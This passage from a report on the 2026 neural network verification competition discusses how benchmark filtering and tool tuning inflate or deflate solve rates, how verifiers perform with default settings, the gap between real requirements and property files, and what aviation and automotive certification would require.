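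This matters most for small benchmarks. Suppose a team tries ten settings on 60 instances, and each setting has an even chance of deciding each instance, independently of the others. The settings are equally good and decide 30 instances on average, but the best of the ten will typically decide about 36. If the team keeps that setting and the organisers use the same 60 instances, the solve rate is 60%. On new instances it would fall to about 50%.

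A new seed can't prevent all tuning, because the networks and the type of property usually stay the same. Some instances don't change either. The ten ACAS Xu properties date from 2017, and the power-grid benchmark comes with a fixed seed.

### Which way selection pushes the solve rate

Several of the competition's practices affect the solve rate, and they do not all push it in the same direction.

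| Practice | Likely effect on the solve rate |
|---|---|
| Proposers simplify networks so that the tools can process them | Raises it |
| Proposers remove properties that basic bound propagation proves | Lowers it |
| Proposers remove properties that a quick attack refutes | Lowers it, and raises the share of proofs |
| The time limits for a benchmark should total at most six hours | Lowers it |
| Teams vote on which track a benchmark enters | Little effect for the best tool in 2026 |
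| Teams adjust their tools to each benchmark | Raises it |
| Benchmarks return year after year | Raises it |

The effect of removing easy instances is simple to calculate if the proposer reports how many there were. Let h be the share of the original instances that remain after filtering, and r the solve rate on those. If the tool can also decide everything that the proposer removed, then

solve rate on the original set = 1 − h(1 − r).

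If a filter keeps 10% of the instances and a tool decides 62% of those, the tool would decide 96.2% of the original set, assuming it decides every instance the filter removed. The 62% measures performance on hard instances, while the 96.2% measures performance on typical ones. The descriptions of the filtered benchmarks explain the filters but don't report the fraction of instances kept, so a reader can't convert one figure into the other.

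Leaving out problems that the tools cannot process has the opposite effect, and nobody can calculate how large that effect is because those problems do not appear in the results.

At least 13 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks come from people who also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team, one of them proposed with outside collaborators. Those seven account for 147 of the 209 regular-track instances on which α,β-CROWN failed to give a correct answer. The team seems to have used its proposals mostly to set problems at the edge of what its tool could do, which lowers the total solve rate. The proposals may still help the team in the ranking if the problems suit its research, since other teams then have to catch up.

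Every proposed benchmark received at least one vote in 2026, so the organisers scored them all. α,β-CROWN decided all 245 instances in the extended track, compared with 94% in the regular track, so the teams did not simply vote the hardest problems out of the regular track. The vote is more closely related to how many tools can handle a benchmark. Only six tools appear in the extended track's ranking, while twelve earned points in the regular track. A user with an unusual network who looked only at the regular track would probably overestimate how many tools could handle it.

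The six-hour limit makes the tools look slower to reach a verdict than they would need to be in practice. The 3,618 instances have a total time budget of 147.5 hours, or about two and a half minutes each on average. At three dollars an hour, a week on one of the competition's machines would cost roughly $500, which is very little for a certification project.

### Tuning to the benchmark

The teams differ in how much they tune their tools. NNV's developers choose the sequence of methods for each benchmark according to the size of the network and its input. David Shriver adjusted only one setting of his tool Agate, the number of subproblems it processes at once. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. It decided 78% of the regular-track instances, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's result is encouraging for users who don't know how to adjust a verifier, but the difference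 between the two tools doesn't measure the effect of tuning, because they use different methods.

The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use it only for reproducing the competition results, recommending the main version for everything else. The two presumably share most of their code, but the competition version is the one that won, so an engineer would have to repeat the relevant tests on the main version before relying on it.

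Teams also have plenty of time to adapt. The names of 15 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks include a year from 2022 to 2024, so most of the problems were at least two years old. Some of the improvement on them, such as support for a new type of layer, would help any user, but some may come from settings that work only for the benchmark networks.

There is little public evidence on how much α,β-CROWN's performance depends on its settings. At the symposium that hosted the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos published a paper on configuring the tool automatically. Ladner and colleagues cite it when explaining that a simple baseline is useful because modern verifiers are complex to configure.

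König, van Rijn and Hoos measured the effect of solver settings on MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers of an older type. Both turn a verification problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, for example 0 or 1 to record whether a ReLU is inactive or active. They then pass the program to a general-purpose solver that has many settings. An automatic search found no single configuration of these settings that was much better than the default on average. A configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one instance and then time out on another that the default solved. The researchers therefore combined several configurations into a portfolio, which reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

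With a time limit of 100 seconds, an instance that takes 800 seconds with default settings is left undecided, but a tool tuned to run ten times faster would decide it in 80. The speed-up from tuning may be smaller for α,β-CROWN, which relies mainly on bound propagation. *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, draws its conclusion about sensitivity to settings specifically for verifiers that use mixed-integer solvers.

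### Default settings on other networks

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) is an independent comparison that gives a better idea of what a new user would experience. It covers eight exact verifiers, run with default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, with 100 images per classifier and an hour for each check. The main experiment allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.012, or about three brightness levels out of 255. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

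The table shows how many checks the three tools with GPU support decided on the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 (photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Tool | MNIST, decided out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, decided out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |

β-CROWN, a predecessor of today's leading tool, came first on one dataset and a distant second on the other. BaDNB came last on the digits and first on the photographs. A competition that ranks tools by a total score hides this kind of difference. On the photographs, β-CROWN left 672 checks undecided, and the other two tools decided 536 of those.

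The high totals also combine proofs of robustness with faults found. On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 decided checks were proofs. On CIFAR-10, only 102 of the 2,364 were, because most of those networks were not robust to changes of this size. Default settings were therefore good enough to find faults in the photograph classifiers, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they can prove such classifiers robust.

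Many failures were errors unrelated to computing time. Each of the five tools without graphics-processor support returned an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 checks, usually because of the network's structure or for no clear reason. Neurify failed on many of the digit networks because they stored images as three-dimensional arrays and it accepts only two or four dimensions. All the networks were in ONNX, the format that each of these tools should in principle support. König and colleagues ran the five tools through a common interface, DNNV, and note that some errors might not occur if a user ran each tool directly.

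Combining two tools decided slightly more checks for the same maximum processor time. On MNIST, with up to an hour per check, VeriNet decided 1,799 checks and nnenum decided 1,754. Together, with up to half an hour each per check, they decided 1,817. A second tool also offers some protection against an unexplained error and can confirm part of the first tool's results.

These experiments used tools from around 2022, and support for different networks has since improved a lot. A tool's default settings can also work well on networks like those its developers use. For example, α,β-CROWN's standard configuration was enough for 95% of Kaulen's robustness checks. The more serious remaining problem for an industrial user is probably the first attempt on an unfamiliar network. The competition doesn't test this, because every team has had a chance to fix its loading errors before the organisers run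 the final test.

### From a requirement to a property file

Suppose a tool loads the company's network and proves the property. Someone still has to show that the property implies what the company wants. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, divide this task into steps. A program s uses a network f for part of its work. Before the network runs, a function e converts real quantities into the numbers it expects, and afterwards a function u converts its output back. A full proof then needs three statements:

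- A(f): the network has property A,
- for every g: if A(g), then B(u∘g∘e),
- for every h: if B(h), then C(s(h)).

u∘g∘e means applying e, then g, then u. Property A concerns the network's raw numbers, property B concerns the same behaviour in real units, and property C concerns the whole program. VNN-COMP tests only property A.

Take an emergency braking system. Its sensor measures distances of up to 200 metres, so e divides the distance by 200. The network returns a number between 0 and 1, and u multiplies it by 5 to get the braking in metres per second squared. The three properties could be

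- A: for every x from 0 to 0.1, f(x) ≥ 0.8,
- B: if an obstacle is at most 20 metres away, the system brakes by at least 4 metres per second squared,
- C: the car does not hit a stationary obstacle that it approaches at up to 12 metres per second.

A implies B because 20/200 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. The engineer needs physics to show C. A car travelling at 12 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops within 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres. This leaves 2 metres, or about a sixth of a second, for the brakes to respond.

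Suppose the company switches to a sensor with a range of 100 metres, and a programmer changes e to divide by 100. An obstacle at 20 metres becomes the input 0.2, but the proof covers inputs only up to 0.1, which now means 10 metres. The tool would still return "unsat" because the network and the property file are unchanged, but the proof no longer guarantees that the car will brake in time.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this distance between real quantities and a network's numbers the *embedding gap*. Another example is a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. An exact property has to cover the two values as separate cases, and ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof remains valid because the range includes both possible values, but a counterexample at 0.97 may describe a situation that can't exist.

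Mistakes in the property file are harder to notice. VNN-LIB files describe violations, so the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand. Suppose a network must brake by at least 4 *and* steer by at most 2 degrees. A violation is then an output that brakes by less than 4 *or* steers by more than 2. If the engineer writes "and" in the violation instead, a tool searches only for outputs that break both rules. It can correctly return "unsat" for a network that brakes too weakly, and every other sound tool would return the same result.

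Cordeiro and colleagues criticised version 1.0 of the format for making such errors likely. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in the file, because each pixel needs its own limits. The format also could not link a property to a dataset, and it had no formal definition, so nobody could prove that a file meant what its author intended.

Version 2.0 solves part of this. It has a formal grammar and strict rules for data types, and its developers supply parsers for several programming languages, so teams no longer have to write their own. Every regular-track benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, and tools fell back on the old one when they could not read something in the new one. Four extended-track benchmarks, with 200 instances, came only in version 2.0. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

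The new format makes property A easier to write and check, but the step from A to B still depends on conversions outside the file. In two experimental higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, an engineer can write a requirement once and refer directly to a dataset, and the software generates the files for the verifiers. Vehicle also lets the engineer describe the conversions e and u, and can pass a proved property to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, for use in a proof about the whole system. CAISAR works with more verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues found no tool that combined all the features they wanted, including a link to training and evidence for proofs.

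The program that runs in the product can also differ from the verified network, and rounding is only one reason. The program may also merge layers or choose different algorithms for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy differed by 6% between image-recognition systems once the comparison included camera noise and image processing.

### What certification would require

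Aviation rules for neural networks are still being developed. EASA issued a second version of its machine learning guidance in 2024 and proposed more formal regulatory material in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, began working together in 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that contain AI. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI, in 2024. It supplements older standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

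These documents differ in detail, but they all cover the whole development process. The table compares their main requirements with what a developer could take from VNN-COMP.

| What the developer has to show | What a benchmark result can supply |
|---|---|
| The requirements are complete and suit the operating conditions | Examples of requirements that tools can process |
| The training and test data represent those conditions | Nothing |
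| The trained network behaves acceptably, including under disturbances | Evidence that tools can prove similar properties in a practical time |
| The installed program behaves like the trained network | Very little, since the tools analyse an ONNX file |
| The verification tool is reliable enough for its purpose | Test cases, including some with known answers |
| The system stays safe in service | Nothing |

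Verification helps most in the case described in the third row, as in the ForMuLA project on bearing life. Even there, a benchmark result is only a reason for a company to try a tool, and the evidence for certification would be the proofs about the company's own network.

The fifth row concerns tool qualification. In aviation, developers must qualify a tool if they use it to replace, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody checks its output separately. The standard DO-330 explains how to do this at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and on the harm an error in the tool could do. A code generator can introduce a fault into flight software, so it may need TQL-1, whereas a verifier can only miss an existing fault, which normally puts it at TQL-5. If developers also use the verifier's proofs to justify skipping other checks,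 such as some of the testing, the level rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

The requirements for TQL-5 are moderate. The developers have to define what they need the tool to do and show by testing that it does this in the environment where they will use it. They don't need access to the tool's source code or its development records. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU, could form part of those tests, and the competition's automatic scripts would make them easy to repeat. The company would have to add tests with its own types of layer and property, and use the same version and settings of the tool throughout. At TQL-4, the company would also need documents about the tool's requirements and development, which a research group may not have written.

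Qualification applies to a particular use in a particular project, so success on 24 benchmarks can't qualify a tool in general. An update may require the company to repeat some of the qualification work, which is a problem for research tools that change every few months. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, also requires a justification that the method is sound. A published proof can provide this for the algorithm, but it doesn't cover the code or rounding errors.

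With checkable proofs, the company could avoid much of this effort by concentrating on qualifying the checker, and frequent updates to the verifier would be less of a problem. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two proof checkers for the verifier Marabou. One is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors. The other is written in Imandra, a language designed for proving things about programs, and uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

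Carmakers take a similar approach under ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars. They rate a tool by whether an error in it could affect safety and by how likely they are to notice the error. A second, independent verifier would make them more likely to notice it. The competition results would help them choose one, because they show which pairs of tools can decide the same kind of problem.

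The results on traffic signs and object detectors suggest that proofs would cover only a small part of the safety argument for a car's camera. A manufacturer would have to rely mainly on testing, evidence about the data, monitoring on the road and other sensors.

### Changes that would make the competition a better measure

Ladner and colleagues suggest scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Results from different years often can't be compared because the instances change, as they probably did in the Collins remaining-life benchmark. A fixed set of instances, with the same time limits and machine each year, would remove this problem. The organisers could also run an old version of a leading tool on new hardware, to separate gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster computers.

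Teams would gradually tune their tools to a fixed set, so the organisers could add a second set from the same source each year and keep it secret until the teams have submitted their tools. If a tool decided 95% of the fixed set and 94% of the secret one, its progress would be real. A drop to 80% on the secret set would suggest that the team had fitted the tool to the known instances.

Ladner and colleagues also want to reduce tuning. The simplest way to measure the effect of tuning would be to run every tool twice, once with a single configuration for all benchmarks and once with its team's chosen settings. The first result would be more relevant to a new user, and the second to a company that could hire an expert. Including a few networks that no team had seen would show how often tools fail to load unfamiliar networks.

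They also suggest a mode that processes many properties of one network together. A company would work more like this, loading a retrained network once and then checking all its requirements. Starting PyRAT separately for each of safeNLP's 1,080 instances takes more than two hours in total.

Proposers could make their benchmarks more informative with little effort by reporting how many instances they removed and why, and by listing every change they made to the original network. For an industrial benchmark, they could also publish the requirement in its original wording and say how large a disturbance or violation the application can tolerate. Readers could then see whether a proof at the benchmark's threshold would help the operator.

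Companies that can't release their networks could still contribute by running the tools privately with the published evaluation platform, subject to the tools' licences. They could report only the size of each network, the type of property and how many properties were proved, refuted or left undecided. They should also report the networks that no tool could load, because the competition's results leave those out.
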